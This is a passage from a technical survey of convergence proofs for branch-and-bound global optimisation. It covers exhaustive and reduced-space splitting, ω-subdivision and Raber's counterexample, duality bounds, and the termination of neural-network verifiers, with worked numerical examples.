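It remains to carry this from one sequence to the whole search. For any j, take a critical descendant N of Mⱼ, and let k be the step at which the algorithm splits it. Since bounds never fall from parent to child, βₖ = β(N) ≥ β(Mⱼ). As βₖ never falls over time either, its limit is at least β(Mⱼ) for every j, and therefore at least f(x̄). But βₖ never exceeds μ, so

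μ ≥ lim βₖ ≥ f(x̄) ≥ μ.

All of these are equal, so βₖ converges to μ and x̄ is a minimiser. If the algorithm has evaluated f at a point yⱼ of D in each Mⱼ, these points converge to x̄ and f(yⱼ) → μ. Since αₖ is never less than μ and is eventually no greater than each f(yⱼ), it also converges to μ, which completes the proof.

In the run shown in the table, the nested sequence is [0, 1], [1/2, 1], [3/4, 1] and so on, and x̄ = 1.

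The condition for αₖ is easy to meet in verification, where the verifier can run the network on any point of the input box. It is harder to meet with general constraints because, as Schwarze, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *The improvement function in branch-and-bound methods for complete global optimization*, finding a single feasible point can be as difficult as solving the whole problem. The theorem still guarantees that the lower bounds converge to the optimal value in that case, but the algorithm may have no feasible point with which to show that they are close to it.

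### Three hypotheses, dropped one at a time

The function f(x) = x − 1.2x² also shows why the theorem needs its hypotheses. In each case below, one hypothesis fails, the other three hold, and the algorithm always splits the node with the smallest lower bound.

If the subdivision is not exhaustive, the lower bounds can fail to converge to the minimum. Suppose the algorithm follows the earlier rule of cutting pieces of length 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on from the left end of the interval. The remaining piece is [a, 1] with a < 1/2, so its lower bound, a − 1.2, stays below −0.7. The pieces already cut off all have higher bounds, so βₖ converges to −0.7, although the minimum is −0.2.

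Strong consistency fails if the algorithm saves time by computing the range of x² once, on [0, 1], and using it for every node. The lower bound on [a, b] is then a − 1.2. This bound is valid and never falls from parent to child, but it is −1.2 on every interval [0, h], however small. Bisection keeps producing smaller intervals starting at 0, where f is close to 0, while βₖ stays at −1.2.

Recomputing every range does not always prevent this if the formula for f has jumps. Wechsung and Barton take a step function that is 0 up to x = 0 and 1 beyond it, and subtract it from itself. The difference is 0 everywhere, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated. On [0, h] each copy ranges over [0, 1], so the lower bound on the difference is −1 for every positive h. They note that replacing the formula by 0 removes the problem, so whether the search converges can depend on how one writes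 the function.

Adding the constraint x ≤ 1/2 shows why deletion by infeasibility is needed. The minimum over the feasible points is now 0, at x = 0. Without an infeasibility test, the algorithm keeps the intervals [1 − h, 1], whose lower bounds converge to f(1) = −0.2, so βₖ converges to −0.2 even though x = 1 is infeasible. Discarding [a, b] whenever a > 1/2 restores convergence to the minimum. This condition matters for hidden-neuron splitting, which can produce unreachable nodes.

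### Depth-first search and missed counterexamples

Depth-first search always continues with the newest open node. It uses little memory because it stores only one path down the tree and the nodes that branch off it. But it is not always bound-improving, and the theorem is false without that hypothesis.

Suppose a verifier must check whether f(x) = x − 1.2x² is nonnegative on [0, 1]. The property is false, since f(1) = −0.2. The verifier bisects intervals, evaluates f at every midpoint, prunes a node if its lower bound is at least 0, and always takes the left child first. It therefore splits [0, 1], [0, 1/2], [0, 1/4] and so on, because the lower bound on [0, h] is −1.2h², which is always too low to prune the node. f is positive at the midpoints of these intervals and of their right-hand siblings. The counterexamples lie between 5/6 and 1, inside the node [1/2, 1], which stays on the list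 and is never split. A verifier that always splits the node with the smallest lower bound finds a counterexample after two splits, at x = 7/8, where f is about −0.044.

The bounds do converge along the path that depth-first search follows, but their limit, f(0) = 0, equals the threshold. If the boxes shrank to a point x̄ where f(x̄) was above the threshold, the lower bounds would eventually exceed it and the verifier would prune the node. If f(x̄) were below the threshold, a midpoint would eventually give a counterexample. With exhaustive splitting and strongly consistent bounds, depth-first search can therefore run forever only if it converges to a point where f equals the threshold exactly. By continuity, such points exist whenever the property holds at some inputs in the box and fails at others by a positive amount, though a particular search need not converge to one.

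Horst and Tuy's theory also has a weaker requirement, *complete* selection. If a node stays open forever, the minimum of f on it must be at least the limit of αₖ. Combined with consistent bounding, this guarantees that αₖ converges to μ. The depth-first search above violates the requirement, because [1/2, 1] stays open forever and contains a point where f is −0.2, while αₖ tends to 0. Always splitting the oldest open node satisfies it, since no node then stays open forever.

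### When a verifier must stop

For a property f > c, a verifier prunes a node once the node's lower bound on f exceeds c, and stops with a counterexample if it finds a point where f ≤ c. Assume that D is the whole input box, the subdivision is exhaustive, and the lower bounds are strongly consistent.

If μ > c, the tree is finite. Suppose it were infinite. Each node has finitely many children, so the tree would contain an infinite nested sequence of nodes Mⱼ. None of these nodes was pruned, so β(Mⱼ) ≤ c for every j. But β(Mⱼ) converges to f(x̄) ≥ μ > c, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't use node selection, so for a true property with a positive margin the verifier can process the nodes in any order, including depth-first.

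A bound on the error of the relaxation also limits the size of the tree. In the opening example, f(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)) on [−1, 1], the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the interval-arithmetic bound on a piece of width w is at most w below the true minimum on that piece. The verifier can therefore prune every piece narrower than the margin. For f > 0.6 the margin is 0.146, and halving the interval four times gives pieces of width 0.125, so 15 splits are enough. For f > 0.7 the margin is 0.046, and the same calculation gives 63. Bisection actually needs only one split for the first property and three for the second. With n inputs, the number of boxes of width w grows like (1/w)ⁿ.

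If μ < c, a verifier with bound-improving selection finds a counterexample after finitely many splits, because αₖ converges to μ and so eventually falls below c.

In the remaining case, μ = c, the search may never end even though all the theorem's hypotheses hold, as in the earlier example with the threshold tanh(tanh 2). The run in the table, with c = −0.2, is another example. The strict property f > −0.2 fails only at x = 1, which the verifier never evaluates if it tries only midpoints. A search with μ = c can still end by luck. Here, a verifier that evaluated endpoints would find the counterexample immediately, and in some other cases the relaxation is exact at the minimiser.

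A tolerance ε > 0 makes the tree finite even when μ = c. The verifier prunes a node once its lower bound exceeds c − ε, which has the same effect as increasing the margin by ε, but it then proves only that f > c − ε. With ε = 0.1, the example above ends after the fifth split in the table. Alternatively, the verifier can stop when αₖ − βₖ ≤ ε, which must happen eventually because both bounds converge to μ.

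How the verifier reports the result also matters. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* describes a verifier for networks whose output is a polynomial in the input. It always selects the node with the smallest lower bound, halves the widest input interval, and stops when the bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The published algorithm reports the property f > 0 as proved if the upper bound is positive, even if the lower bound is not. It could therefore report the property as proved when it is violated by less than 10⁻⁶. Reporting the lower bound in such cases would avoid this.

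A tolerance can also be part of the question. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) use one in *Iterated Narrow Networks* to avoid the unsettled decidability questions described earlier. For a given δ, the answer must be yes if some input produces an output within δ of a specified region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away from it. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks with only six neurons per layer. So the tolerance makes the question decidable, but the worst cases are still likely to take exponential time.

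### The definitions in current use

Recent papers use the same conditions, sometimes under different names. Schwarze and colleagues define a lower bounding procedure as *convergent* if its bounds have the same limit as the true minima along every exhaustive sequence of boxes. For continuous functions, this is strong consistency. *A graphical framework for global optimization of mixed-integer nonlinear programs* also uses *convergent*, but requires the bounds to be monotone as well. It calls bounds *consistent* if they are monotone, a much weaker condition than Horst and Tuy's consistency. The constant bound −1.2 on every node of the earlier example is consistent in this sense, though it doesn't establish what the minimum is.

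The algorithm of Schwarze and colleagues looks for all the minimisers instead of one, and returns a set of boxes that covers them to within given tolerances. To prove that it stops, they assume an infinite run, as in the proof above. They then extract a sequence of boxes that shrinks to a point and show that the algorithm must eventually discard or accept one of them. This proof is harder because each iteration may split both the box under examination and another that might contain a better point, so the boxes that the algorithm examines need not be nested. They call a sequence *weakly exhaustive* if each of its boxes lies inside the corresponding box of an exhaustive sequence, and show that convergent bounds still become exact along it.

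Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2025) apply the book's definitions directly in *A Scalable Global Optimization Algorithm for Constrained Clustering*. Their problem is to place cluster centres to minimize the sum of squared distances from the data points to their nearest centres. To prove strong consistency, they use a lower bound that allows different centres within the node for each data point. For example, with data points at 0 and 1 and a single centre z, the objective is z² + (1 − z)², whose minimum is 1/2 at z = 1/2. On [0, 1], the bound uses z = 0 for the first data point and z = 1 for the second, so it equals 0. On [0.4, 0.6], it uses 0.4 and 0.6 and equals 0.32. As the interval shrinks to the point 1/2, both values of z converge to 1/2 and the bound converges to the minimum, 1/2. In the general proof, the centres used for each data point likewise converge to the only point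 left in the node, so by continuity the bound converges to the objective's value there.

Fasiku and Tang (2026) use a slightly different form of the condition on node selection in *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization*. They assume that the algorithm eventually splits every region that can determine the global lower bound. The algorithm can therefore postpone such a region while it works on others, which is useful when several processors share the search. The proof above needs little change. If N has the smallest lower bound at step k and the algorithm splits it later, β(N) still equals βₖ. An infinite run has infinitely many such nodes, so they can replace the critical nodes in the proof.

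## 1991–2001: convergence without exhaustive splitting

Exhaustive subdivision is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. The proof of Horst and Tuy's theorem uses it only to make the lower bound on a node approach the true minimum on that node, and bounds can become exact on nodes that never become small.

Branch-and-bound can converge under a weaker condition than exhaustive splitting. Suppose the relaxation over a node M has its minimum β(M) at a point x that satisfies all the original constraints. The minimum of f on M then lies between β(M) and f(x). The algorithm evaluates f at x, so the best value it has found is at most f(x). With a tolerance ε, it prunes M once f(x) − β(M) is at most ε. The search therefore stops if this difference comes arbitrarily close to zero along every infinite nested sequence of nodes, even if the nodes don't shrink to points.

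### The largest-gap rule

*An Algorithm for Separable Nonconvex Programming Problems* (Falk and Soland, 1969) presents an early algorithm of this kind. The objective is a sum of one-variable functions, g(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), which need not be convex. The algorithm splits the feasible set and solves a problem with a convex objective on each piece. The paper gives two splitting rules, which converge under different requirements on the functions. *An Algorithm for Separable Nonconvex Programming Problems II* (Soland, 1971) extends the method to constraints of the same separable form.

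*Linear Programs With an Additional Separable Concave Constraint* (Kuno and Shi, 2004) describes the version for concave functions on a polytope. On a box with sides [lⱼ, uⱼ], the chord hⱼ joining the endpoints of gⱼ lies on or below gⱼ. The sum h of the chords is linear, so a linear program can minimise it over the part of the polytope inside the box. At the solution x, the relaxation gap of variable j is gⱼ(xⱼ) − hⱼ(xⱼ), and the gaps add up to g(x) − h(x). The largest-gap rule picks the variable with the largest gap and cuts its interval at xⱼ. The new chord in each child then meets gⱼ at xⱼ.

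The earlier cone-splitting example has this form. Its objective is −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², on the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). On the box [0, 3] × [0, 3] the chords add up to −2 − x − y, whose minimum on the quadrilateral is −6, at (2, 2). The objective there is −2, and each variable contributes 2 to the gap. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie by splitting x at 2. For x in [0, 2] the chords add up to −2 − y, with minimum −5 at (0, 3). For x in [2, 3] they add up to 4 − 3x − y, with minimum −5 at (3, 0). The objective equals −5 at both points, so the search ends, although the interval for y is still [0, 3].

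To prove convergence in general, suppose the rule produces an infinite nested sequence of boxes. There are only n variables, so it splits some variable q infinitely often. The left endpoints of q's intervals never decrease and the right endpoints never increase, so both converge. When the rule cuts q's interval at x_q, that point replaces one of the endpoints, so the distance d between x_q and the endpoint it replaces must tend to zero.

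The chord meets the curve at that endpoint. If no gⱼ has a slope steeper than L, then no chord does either, so the gap of q is at most 2Ld. Since q had the largest gap, every other gap is at most 2Ld too, and

g(x) − h(x) ≤ 2nLd → 0.

The limit covers only the steps that split q, which is enough because pruning one box ends the sequence. With a different rule for choosing variables, the same argument would show that one gap vanishes but would not bound the others. The argument can bound the gaps one variable at a time because each nonlinear term depends on a single variable, as a neuron's output depends on its pre-activation.

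### ω-subdivision

Most concave functions are not sums of one-variable functions. For these, ω-subdivision splits at the relaxation's solution, ω, as Tuy's 1964 algorithm did for cones. The rule also works for simplices with Horst's relaxation, the linear function that equals f at the corners. Each child has ω in place of one corner that has a positive weight when ω is written as a weighted average of the corners, so an n-dimensional simplex has at most n + 1 children. Since ω is a corner of every child, each child's linear function equals f at ω.

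This resembles the largest-gap rule, but the proof above does not apply, because the linear function on a thin simplex can be far steeper than f. An example is f(x, y) = −x² on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, h). The linear function equals −1/2 at the midpoint of the base and −1/4 at the third corner, so its slope in the y direction is 1/(4h). Halfway between these two points, the linear function equals −3/8 and f equals −1/4. The gap there is 1/8 for every positive h, even though the third corner, where the two functions are equal, is only h/2 away.

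According to Kuno and Ishihama, none of the rules designed to guarantee convergence was more efficient than ω-subdivision in practice. Tuy's *Normal conical algorithm for concave minimization over polytopes* (1991) offered one compromise, replacing exhaustive subdivision with *normal* subdivision to speed up convergence. Raber describes normal algorithms as mixtures of ω-subdivision and bisection, and notes that Horst and Tuy extended them from cones to simplices.

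Around the same time, Tuy proved that pure ω-subdivision of cones converges under a nondegeneracy condition. The condition requires every nested sequence of cones to have a subsequence whose cuts stay at least some fixed positive distance from the apex. In 2013, Kuno and Ishihama still considered it an open question whether the condition always holds.

Two proofs that did not need the condition appeared in the late 1990s. The first was Jaumard and Meyer's *On the Convergence of Cone Splitting Algorithms with ω-Subdivisions*, a 1996 report revised in 1998. Locatelli's *Finiteness of conical algorithms with ω-subdivisions* (1999) used a different method to prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps for any ε > 0 and converges for ε = 0. Locatelli and Raber then proved convergence for the simplicial algorithm in *On convergence of the simplicial branch-and-bound algorithm based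 on omega-subdivisions* (2000).

### A proof for cones

Jaumard and Meyer's main idea was to pair each cut with a second hyperplane that supports the whole polytope, not just the part inside the cone. Kuno and Ishihama's later proof also uses such hyperplanes and is short enough to outline here.

Place the apex at the origin, and let ω maximise c over the part of the polytope inside the cone. The algorithm discards cones with c(ω) ≤ 1, so c(ω) > 1 throughout an infinite nested sequence. Let α be the best value found, and let γ = α − ε with ε > 0. The ray through ω crosses the cut at a point u and leaves the region where f ≥ γ at a point e. The point ω lies between u and e because c(ω) > 1 and f(ω) ≥ α. If u and e came arbitrarily close together, f(ω) would come arbitrarily close to f(e) = γ, which is impossible because f(ω) ≥ γ + ε. To rule out an infinite sequence, it is therefore enough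 to show that it would bring u and e arbitrarily close together.

The dual of the linear program assigns a weight to each side of the polytope that does not pass through the apex. Together these weights define a linear function s with three properties:

- On the cone, s is at least c, and the two are equal on the smallest face that contains ω.
- On the whole polytope, s is at most c(ω).
- The slope of s stays below some fixed limit L for every cone in the sequence.

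The slope is bounded because all the sides used lie at a positive distance from the apex and c(ω) never increases from one cone to the next. In the earlier example, the lower cone has the cut 0.333x + 0.054y = 1 after the split. For this cone, s is (2x + y)/6, and the line s = 1 is a side of the quadrilateral.

Each edge of a cone has an endpoint where it leaves the region f ≥ γ. These endpoints satisfy s ≥ 1 for the function s of that cone and of every earlier cone. The point u is a weighted average of these endpoints, so it satisfies the same inequalities. The points u are bounded, so a subsequence converges, and its limit satisfies s ≥ 1 for every s in the sequence. Because the functions s have slopes of at most L, points far along the subsequence almost satisfy s ≥ 1 for later cones too.

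After the split, e is the endpoint of a new edge. A later ω gives such an edge positive weight infinitely often, because otherwise n successive splits would eventually produce a cone whose edges were all new and all had zero weight. For the s of a later cone in which the edge has positive weight, s(e) = c(e) = 1. Since u lies on the same ray as e, s(u) is the ratio of their distances from the apex. This ratio tends to 1, so u and e come arbitrarily close together, which completes the proof.

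For simplices, Raber's thesis extends the result to polytopes from which further constraints remove convex regions. The feasible set may be nonconvex or disconnected, but ω-subdivision still takes finite time to find an approximate solution or show that no feasible point exists. The algorithm must solve the convex subproblems exactly, and the concave part of the objective must be strictly concave. Moving a small quadratic term from the convex part to the concave part can ensure strict concavity.

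ω-subdivision can also stop without any tolerance. Raber proves this for concave minimisation over a polytope if every corner of the starting simplex outside the polytope violates exactly one of its constraints, and f is lower at those corners than anywhere in the polytope. The second requirement can always be met by modifying f outside the polytope. The first is restrictive, but for a hypercube a suitable starting simplex exists. With bisection, by contrast, Raber notes that one can construct examples that converge but never finish.

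### Splitting only one edge

ω-subdivision has the disadvantage that one split may produce n + 1 simplices. *ω-bisection*, which Kuno and Buckland introduced for simplices and Kuno and Ishihama for cones, produces only two children. Kuno and Ishihama generalised it in 2015 to a rule that produces at most k children.

With k = 2, their rule takes each pair of corners with positive weights in ω and rescales the two weights to add up to 1, which gives a point on the edge between the corners. It splits the edge whose point is farthest from its nearer end. In an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at corners 1, 2 and 3, these distances are 0.375 for edge 1–2, 0.286 for edge 1–3 and 0.4 for edge 2–3. The rule therefore splits edge 2–3, and both children keep corner 1, which has the largest weight.

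The convergence proof assumes that f is strictly concave, so the linear function equals f only at the corners. A version of the argument for cones shows that the gap at the split point comes arbitrarily close to zero, so the split point must approach a corner. Since the rule chooses the point farthest from the corners, the points on the other edges must approach corners too, and the gap at ω also vanishes. Kuno and his coauthors report that ω-bisection made both the simplicial and conical algorithms more efficient.

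### Raber's counterexample

The proofs for ω-subdivision rely on the flat sides of the polytope. Raber's counterexample is to minimise f(x, y) = −x² − y² over a convex region with a curved boundary, made up of the left half of the unit disc and the right half of the ellipse x²/4 + y² ≤ 1. The minimum is −4, at (2, 0).

The starting triangle has corners (3, 0), (−1, −2) and (−1, 4) and contains the whole region. The relaxation keeps the curved constraints. Its linear function on the starting triangle is −9 − 2y, with minimum −11 at ω = (0, 1).

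Splitting at (0, 1) produces three triangles. The one that contains the true minimiser (2, 0) has a lower bound of −7.47, and the one above it has a lower bound of −6.21. The third triangle, with corners (0, 1), (−1, −2) and (−1, 4), has a lower bound of −9.198, so the algorithm splits it next. After every later split, the child that keeps the corners (−1, −2) and (−1, 4) again has the smallest bound, so the algorithm splits that child next.

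| Splits so far | Lower bound | ω | Slope of the linear function in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | −9.198 | (−0.981, 0.196) | 10 |
| 2 | −9.0046 | (−0.99999, 0.0046) | 432 |
| 3 | −9.0000027 | (−1 + 4 × 10⁻¹², 0.0000027) | 748,000 |

The triangles flatten onto the segment from (−1, −2) to (−1, 4), and ω converges to (−1, 0). The linear interpolation between the ends of the segment is −9 at that point, while f is −1, so the gap tends to 8. Each new linear function is exact at the previous ω but falls by about 8 over the short distance to the next ω. The smallest bound stays below −9, and the algorithm never returns to the triangle that contains (2, 0). The best value it finds is −3.4, so a small tolerance would not help.

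For polytopes, Raber's proof compares ω with a feasible point on the limiting face, which here is the segment. The proof works only if the distance between the two becomes negligible compared with ω's weight on the corners that keep changing. The only feasible point on the segment is (−1, 0), where the circle touches it, and the distance from ω to that point instead settles at about eight times the weight.

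### The repair and its cost

Raber fixes the rule by counting how many splits each corner has lasted through. If at least two corners have each lasted through more than a fixed number N of splits, the algorithm bisects the longest edge. Otherwise it splits at ω.

The rule works because, under pure ω-subdivision, an infinite nested sequence of simplices shrinks to the face spanned by the corners that eventually stop changing. If the algorithm bisects only finitely often, at most one corner can stay fixed, so the simplices shrink to a point. If it bisects infinitely often, either the simplices still shrink to a point or some of the ω-splits occur ever closer to a corner, where the relaxation becomes nearly exact and the algorithm prunes the node. The modified algorithm therefore needs only finitely many steps to find an approximate solution or show that no feasible point exists, provided the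 solver for the convex subproblems is accurate enough.

In the counterexample, with N = 4 and exact arithmetic, the sixth split is a bisection at (−1, 1). Both children have lower bounds of at least −5, so the algorithm finally selects the triangle with the bound −7.47, which contains the minimiser.

Raber tested the rules on random problems with quadratic objectives and constraints, 50 for each combination of n variables and p constraints. The modified rule used N = 2n and split at ω about 91.5% of the time. A more cautious rule split at ω only if ω was feasible and the gaps in both the objective and the constraints were larger there than at the midpoint of the longest edge. A run failed if it needed more than 200,000 subproblems. The table gives the number of problems solved and the average time for those problems.

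| n | p | Bisection | Modified ω-subdivision | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50, 0.22 s | 50, 0.13 s | 50, 0.18 s |
| 4 | 4 | 50, 3.62 s | 49, 19.8 s | 50, 3.42 s |
| 6 | 6 | 50, 37.1 s | 36, 404 s | 50, 37.0 s |
| 8 | 16 | 50, 164 s | 5, 2,106 s | 50, 167 s |

Modified ω-subdivision was often faster on the smallest problems but became unreliable as the number of variables and constraints grew. The cautious rule did well largely because it nearly always bisected. For n = 8 and p = 16, it split at ω in only 0.0026% of cases. Raber concluded that bisection was the best choice for these problems. Thin simplices could make the convex subproblems ill-conditioned, and ω often violated the original constraints, so it was a poor indicator of where the true solution lay. In concave minimisation over a polytope, where ω-subdivision has worked well in practice, ω is always feasible.

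## 1997–2017: splitting only some of the variables

The largest-gap rule of Falk and Soland may leave a variable unsplit, but it does not specify in advance which one. In the 1990s, researchers began to look for variables that an algorithm could exclude from splitting at the start. Halving only k of n intervals produces 2ᵏ boxes instead of 2ⁿ. Hidden-neuron splitting raises the same question of which variables can be left unsplit without losing convergence.

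### Leaving the convex variables whole

Suppose we want to minimise x² − y² subject to x + y = 0, with x and y in [−1, 1]. The objective is 0 at every permitted point, so the property x² − y² > −0.5 holds with a margin of 0.5. The relaxation can keep x² unchanged because x² is convex, but it replaces −y² by its chord, which is −1 everywhere on [−1, 1]. The lower bound at the root is therefore −1, attained at x = y = 0.

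If the algorithm halves the interval for y and leaves x at [−1, 1], the chord on [0, 1] is −y. Since x = −y, the relaxation minimises y² − y, and the bound is −0.25. The other half has the same bound, so the proof ends after one split. When y's interval has width w, the bound is at least −w²/4.

If the algorithm splits only x and leaves y at [−1, 1], the chord stays at −1. Some node always contains x = 0, so its lower bound is −1 and the search stalls. Propagating the constraint prevents this. For instance, when x is in [0, 1], y must be in [−1, 0], which raises the bound to −0.25.

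Epperly and Pistikopoulos (1997), in *A Reduced Space Branch and Bound Algorithm for Global optimization*, gave a general algorithm of this kind with a convergence proof. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *Convergence-Order Analysis of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms for Constrained Problems*, restate its conditions. The variables form two groups, x and y, and the algorithm splits only y. The objective and every inequality constraint must have the form

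A(x) + Σᵢ Bᵢ(x)Cᵢ(y) + D(y),

where:

1. A and every Bᵢ are convex.
2. Every Cᵢ and D are continuous.
3. Strongly consistent convex and concave relaxations are available for every Cᵢ and D, so these relaxations become exact as the box for y shrinks to a point.
4. Every Bᵢ and Cᵢ has tight, continuous bounds.
5. For each i, either Bᵢ is linear or Cᵢ is never negative.

An equality constraint counts as two opposite inequalities, so it must be affine in x for every fixed y.

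Conditions 1 and 5 make each function convex in x for every fixed y. Without condition 5, a function could contain the term x²y, which is close to the concave function −x² when y is close to −1. If the interval for x stays at [−1, 1], any convex relaxation of this term is then about 1 too low at x = 0, however short the interval for y.

Under the five conditions, if the splitting of y is exhaustive and node selection is bound-improving, every limit point of the relaxations' solutions solves the original problem. The proof resembles that of Horst and Tuy's theorem. Along a nested sequence, the boxes for y shrink to a point ȳ. The x-parts of the solutions stay in a closed, bounded set, so a subsequence converges to some x̄. If the relaxation gaps vanish over the whole range of x, then (x̄, ȳ) satisfies the constraints and the lower bounds converge to the objective value there. As in the earlier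 proof, that value must be the minimum.

The product terms need the most care because one factor keeps its full range. For −xy with x in [−1, 1] and y in [l, u], the relaxation is the larger of the linear functions y − u − ux and l − y − lx. Its gap is the smaller of (1 + x)(u − y) and (1 − x)(y − l). The factors 1 + x and 1 − x can be as large as 2, but u − y and y − l shrink with the interval for y, and the gap is at most half the width of that interval.

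Kannan and Barton use this objective with the constraint x + y ≤ 1 and y in [0, 1]. The minimum is −0.25, at (0.5, 0.5). The table follows one nested sequence of nodes, first with the range of x unchanged and then with it narrowed to [−1, 1 − l], which the constraint allows because y ≥ l.

| Interval for y | Lower bound, x in [−1, 1] | Lower bound, x in [−1, 1 − l] |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −0.667 | −0.667 |
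| [0, 0.5] | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| [0.25, 0.5] | −0.333 | −0.297 |
| [0.375, 0.5] | −0.294 | −0.263 |
| [0.4375, 0.5] | −0.273 | −0.254 |

Both columns converge to −0.25, but the error shrinks in proportion to the interval's width in the first column and to the square of the width in the second. The algorithm could instead split x and leave y whole, since −xy is also linear in y for fixed x.

In *Construction of Validated Uniqueness Regions for Nonlinear Programs*, Kearfott notes that Epperly and Pistikopoulos's experiments showed a clear advantage for splitting fewer variables. Kearfott did not see that advantage in a program that also accounted rigorously for rounding errors, possibly because the program lacked rigorous versions of some techniques for narrowing the unsplit intervals.

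### Splitting quantities inside a formula

Branch-and-bound can split the intermediate results of a formula instead of its original variables. Kearfott, Castille and Tyagi proposed this in about 2010 in *A General Framework for Convexity Analysis*, inspired by talks by the optimisation researcher Christodoulos Floudas. Their program breaks the formula into single operations and gives each result its own variable. It marks the nonconvex operations, for which a tight relaxation requires splitting. It then chooses marked variables to split so that every path back from the objective or a constraint either reaches one of them or meets only convex operations.

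The program divides the chosen intervals into a grid before the search begins, then solves a linear relaxation on each cell. The number of cells is therefore known in advance, and the cells are easy to divide among several processors.

One of the paper's examples is to minimise (x₁x₂ − 1)² with x₁ and x₂ in [−2, 2]. Only the product v = x₁x₂ needs splitting. Its interval is [−4, 4], and on eight pieces of length 1 the minima of (v − 1)² are 16, 9, 4, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4. (The paper lists 1, 4 and 9 for the last three pieces, which are the values at their upper endpoints.) The minimum is 0, at v = 1, so every point of the curve x₁x₂ = 1 in the box is a minimiser. GlobSol, a branch-and-bound program that looks for all minimisers, had to cover the curve with small boxes and had not finished after 50,000 of them.

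Splitting v works so well because x₁ and x₂ appear nowhere else in the formula. Another of the paper's examples is (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² − (x₁² + x₂² − 1)² with both variables in [−1, 1]. Its minimum is about −0.518, at x₁ = x₂ ≈ 0.27. Kearfott and colleagues write that splitting the second square is sufficient, and they state the relaxation in terms of the two squares alone. But the squares are independent in this relaxation. On the cell where the second square lies between 1 − h and 1, the first can be 0 in the relaxation, so the lower bound is −1 for every h. In the original problem, the second square equals 1 only at the origin and the four corners of the box, where the first is at least 1.

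The paper's main algorithm instead chooses a grid over x₁² and x₂², which does not guarantee convergence either. If both lie between 1 − h and 1, then x₁ and x₂ are each close to −1 or 1. A program that stores a single interval for each variable has to use [−1, 1] for x₁ and x₂. The relaxation then allows x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 together with x₁² = x₂² = 1, so the lower bound is again −1, however fine the grid is. Splitting x₁ and x₂ at zero first would solve this, because a short interval for x₁² would then imply a short interval for x₁, and likewise for x₂.

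### Bounds from multipliers

A lower bound can also come from moving the constraints into the objective. To minimise f subject to g ≤ 0 and h = 0, one chooses multipliers s ≥ 0 and t, and minimises f + s·g + t·h over the whole node, ignoring the constraints. The result is a lower bound because s·g is at most 0 and t·h is 0 at any feasible point. The dual value is the best bound over all choices of multipliers. It may be below the true minimum, and the difference is the duality gap. *Global minimization by reducing the duality gap* (Ben-Tal, Eiger and Gershovitz, 1994) reduced this gap by partitioning the set of values that some of the variables can take.

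In the earlier example with x² − y² and x + y = 0, take the node with y in [0, 1] and the multiplier t = 1. The function to minimise is then (x² + x) + (y − y²). The first bracket is at least −0.25 and the second is at least 0, so the bound is −0.25, the same as the chord gave. Kannan and Barton quote a result of Dür and Horst that explains why the two bounds agree. Under a strong duality assumption, the dual value for linear constraints equals the bound from the tightest convex relaxation of the objective.

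Dür (2001), in *Dual bounding procedures lead to convergent Branch–and–Bound algorithms*, improved the convergence theory and showed how to use the dual value to detect an empty node. Kannan and Barton restate the second result for continuous f, g and h, with x and y in compact (closed and bounded) convex sets. The dual value is infinite exactly when no pair with g ≤ 0 and h = 0 lies in the convex hull of all the pairs (g, h) on the node, which is the smallest convex set containing them. This equivalence needs only compactness and continuity, although their setting also assumes that f and g are convex in x for fixed y and that h is linear in x up to a constant.

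The dual value can therefore be finite even when a node is empty. Suppose y is in [−1, 1] and the constraints are y = 0 and y² ≥ 1/2, so h = y and g = 1/2 − y². No y satisfies both constraints. But the pairs (g, h) at the two endpoints are (−1/2, −1) and (−1/2, 1), and their average, (−1/2, 0), satisfies g ≤ 0 and h = 0, so the dual value is finite. Splitting at 0 makes it infinite on both halves. On [0, 1], g + h = 1/2 + y − y² is at least 1/2, so increasing both multipliers together raises the bound without limit. The same argument works on [−1, 0] with g − h. Wang and colleagues' ReLU verifier uses multipliers on its split constraints to the same effect.

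If the algorithm splits all the variables exhaustively, compactness and continuity are enough for the search to converge. Every infinite nested sequence of nodes then shrinks to a point. If that point violates a constraint, so does every point in a sufficiently small node around it, and a large multiplier on that constraint prunes the node. If the point is feasible, even zero multipliers give a bound equal to the minimum of f on the node, which converges to the value of f at the point. With bound-improving selection, the proof of Horst and Tuy's theorem then applies.

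Dür and Horst (1997), in *Lagrange Duality and Partitioning Techniques in Nonconvex Global Optimization*, showed that the duality gap vanishes in the limit for partly convex problems when only the nonconvex variables, y, are split. According to Kannan and Barton, this result assumes exhaustive splitting of y, bound-improving selection, and a constraint qualification for the relaxation that replaces each function by its tightest convex relaxation. A constraint qualification is a condition, such as the existence of a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, that guarantees suitable multipliers exist. Thoai (2002), in *Convergence of duality bound method in partly convex programming*, argued that some of the strict assumptions in the literature were avoidable. *On solving nonconvex optimization problems by reducing the duality gap* (2005) reported that some recent results on such problems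 were incorrect.

When the sets are compact and the functions are continuous, a direct argument works without the constraint qualification. Suppose the boxes for y shrink to ȳ. With y fixed at ȳ, the problem is convex in x over a compact set. If it is feasible, its dual value equals its minimum, though the multipliers may have to grow without bound to approach it. For any η > 0, some fixed multipliers give a bound within η of this minimum. By continuity, their bound on the shrinking nodes converges to their bound at ȳ. The nodes' dual values are at least as high as the bound from these multipliers, so in the limit they fall short of the minimum at ȳ by at most η, which can be as small as we like. If no x is feasible at ȳ, some multipliers make s·g + t·h positive for every x. They still do so on sufficiently small nodes, and scaling them up prunes those nodes.

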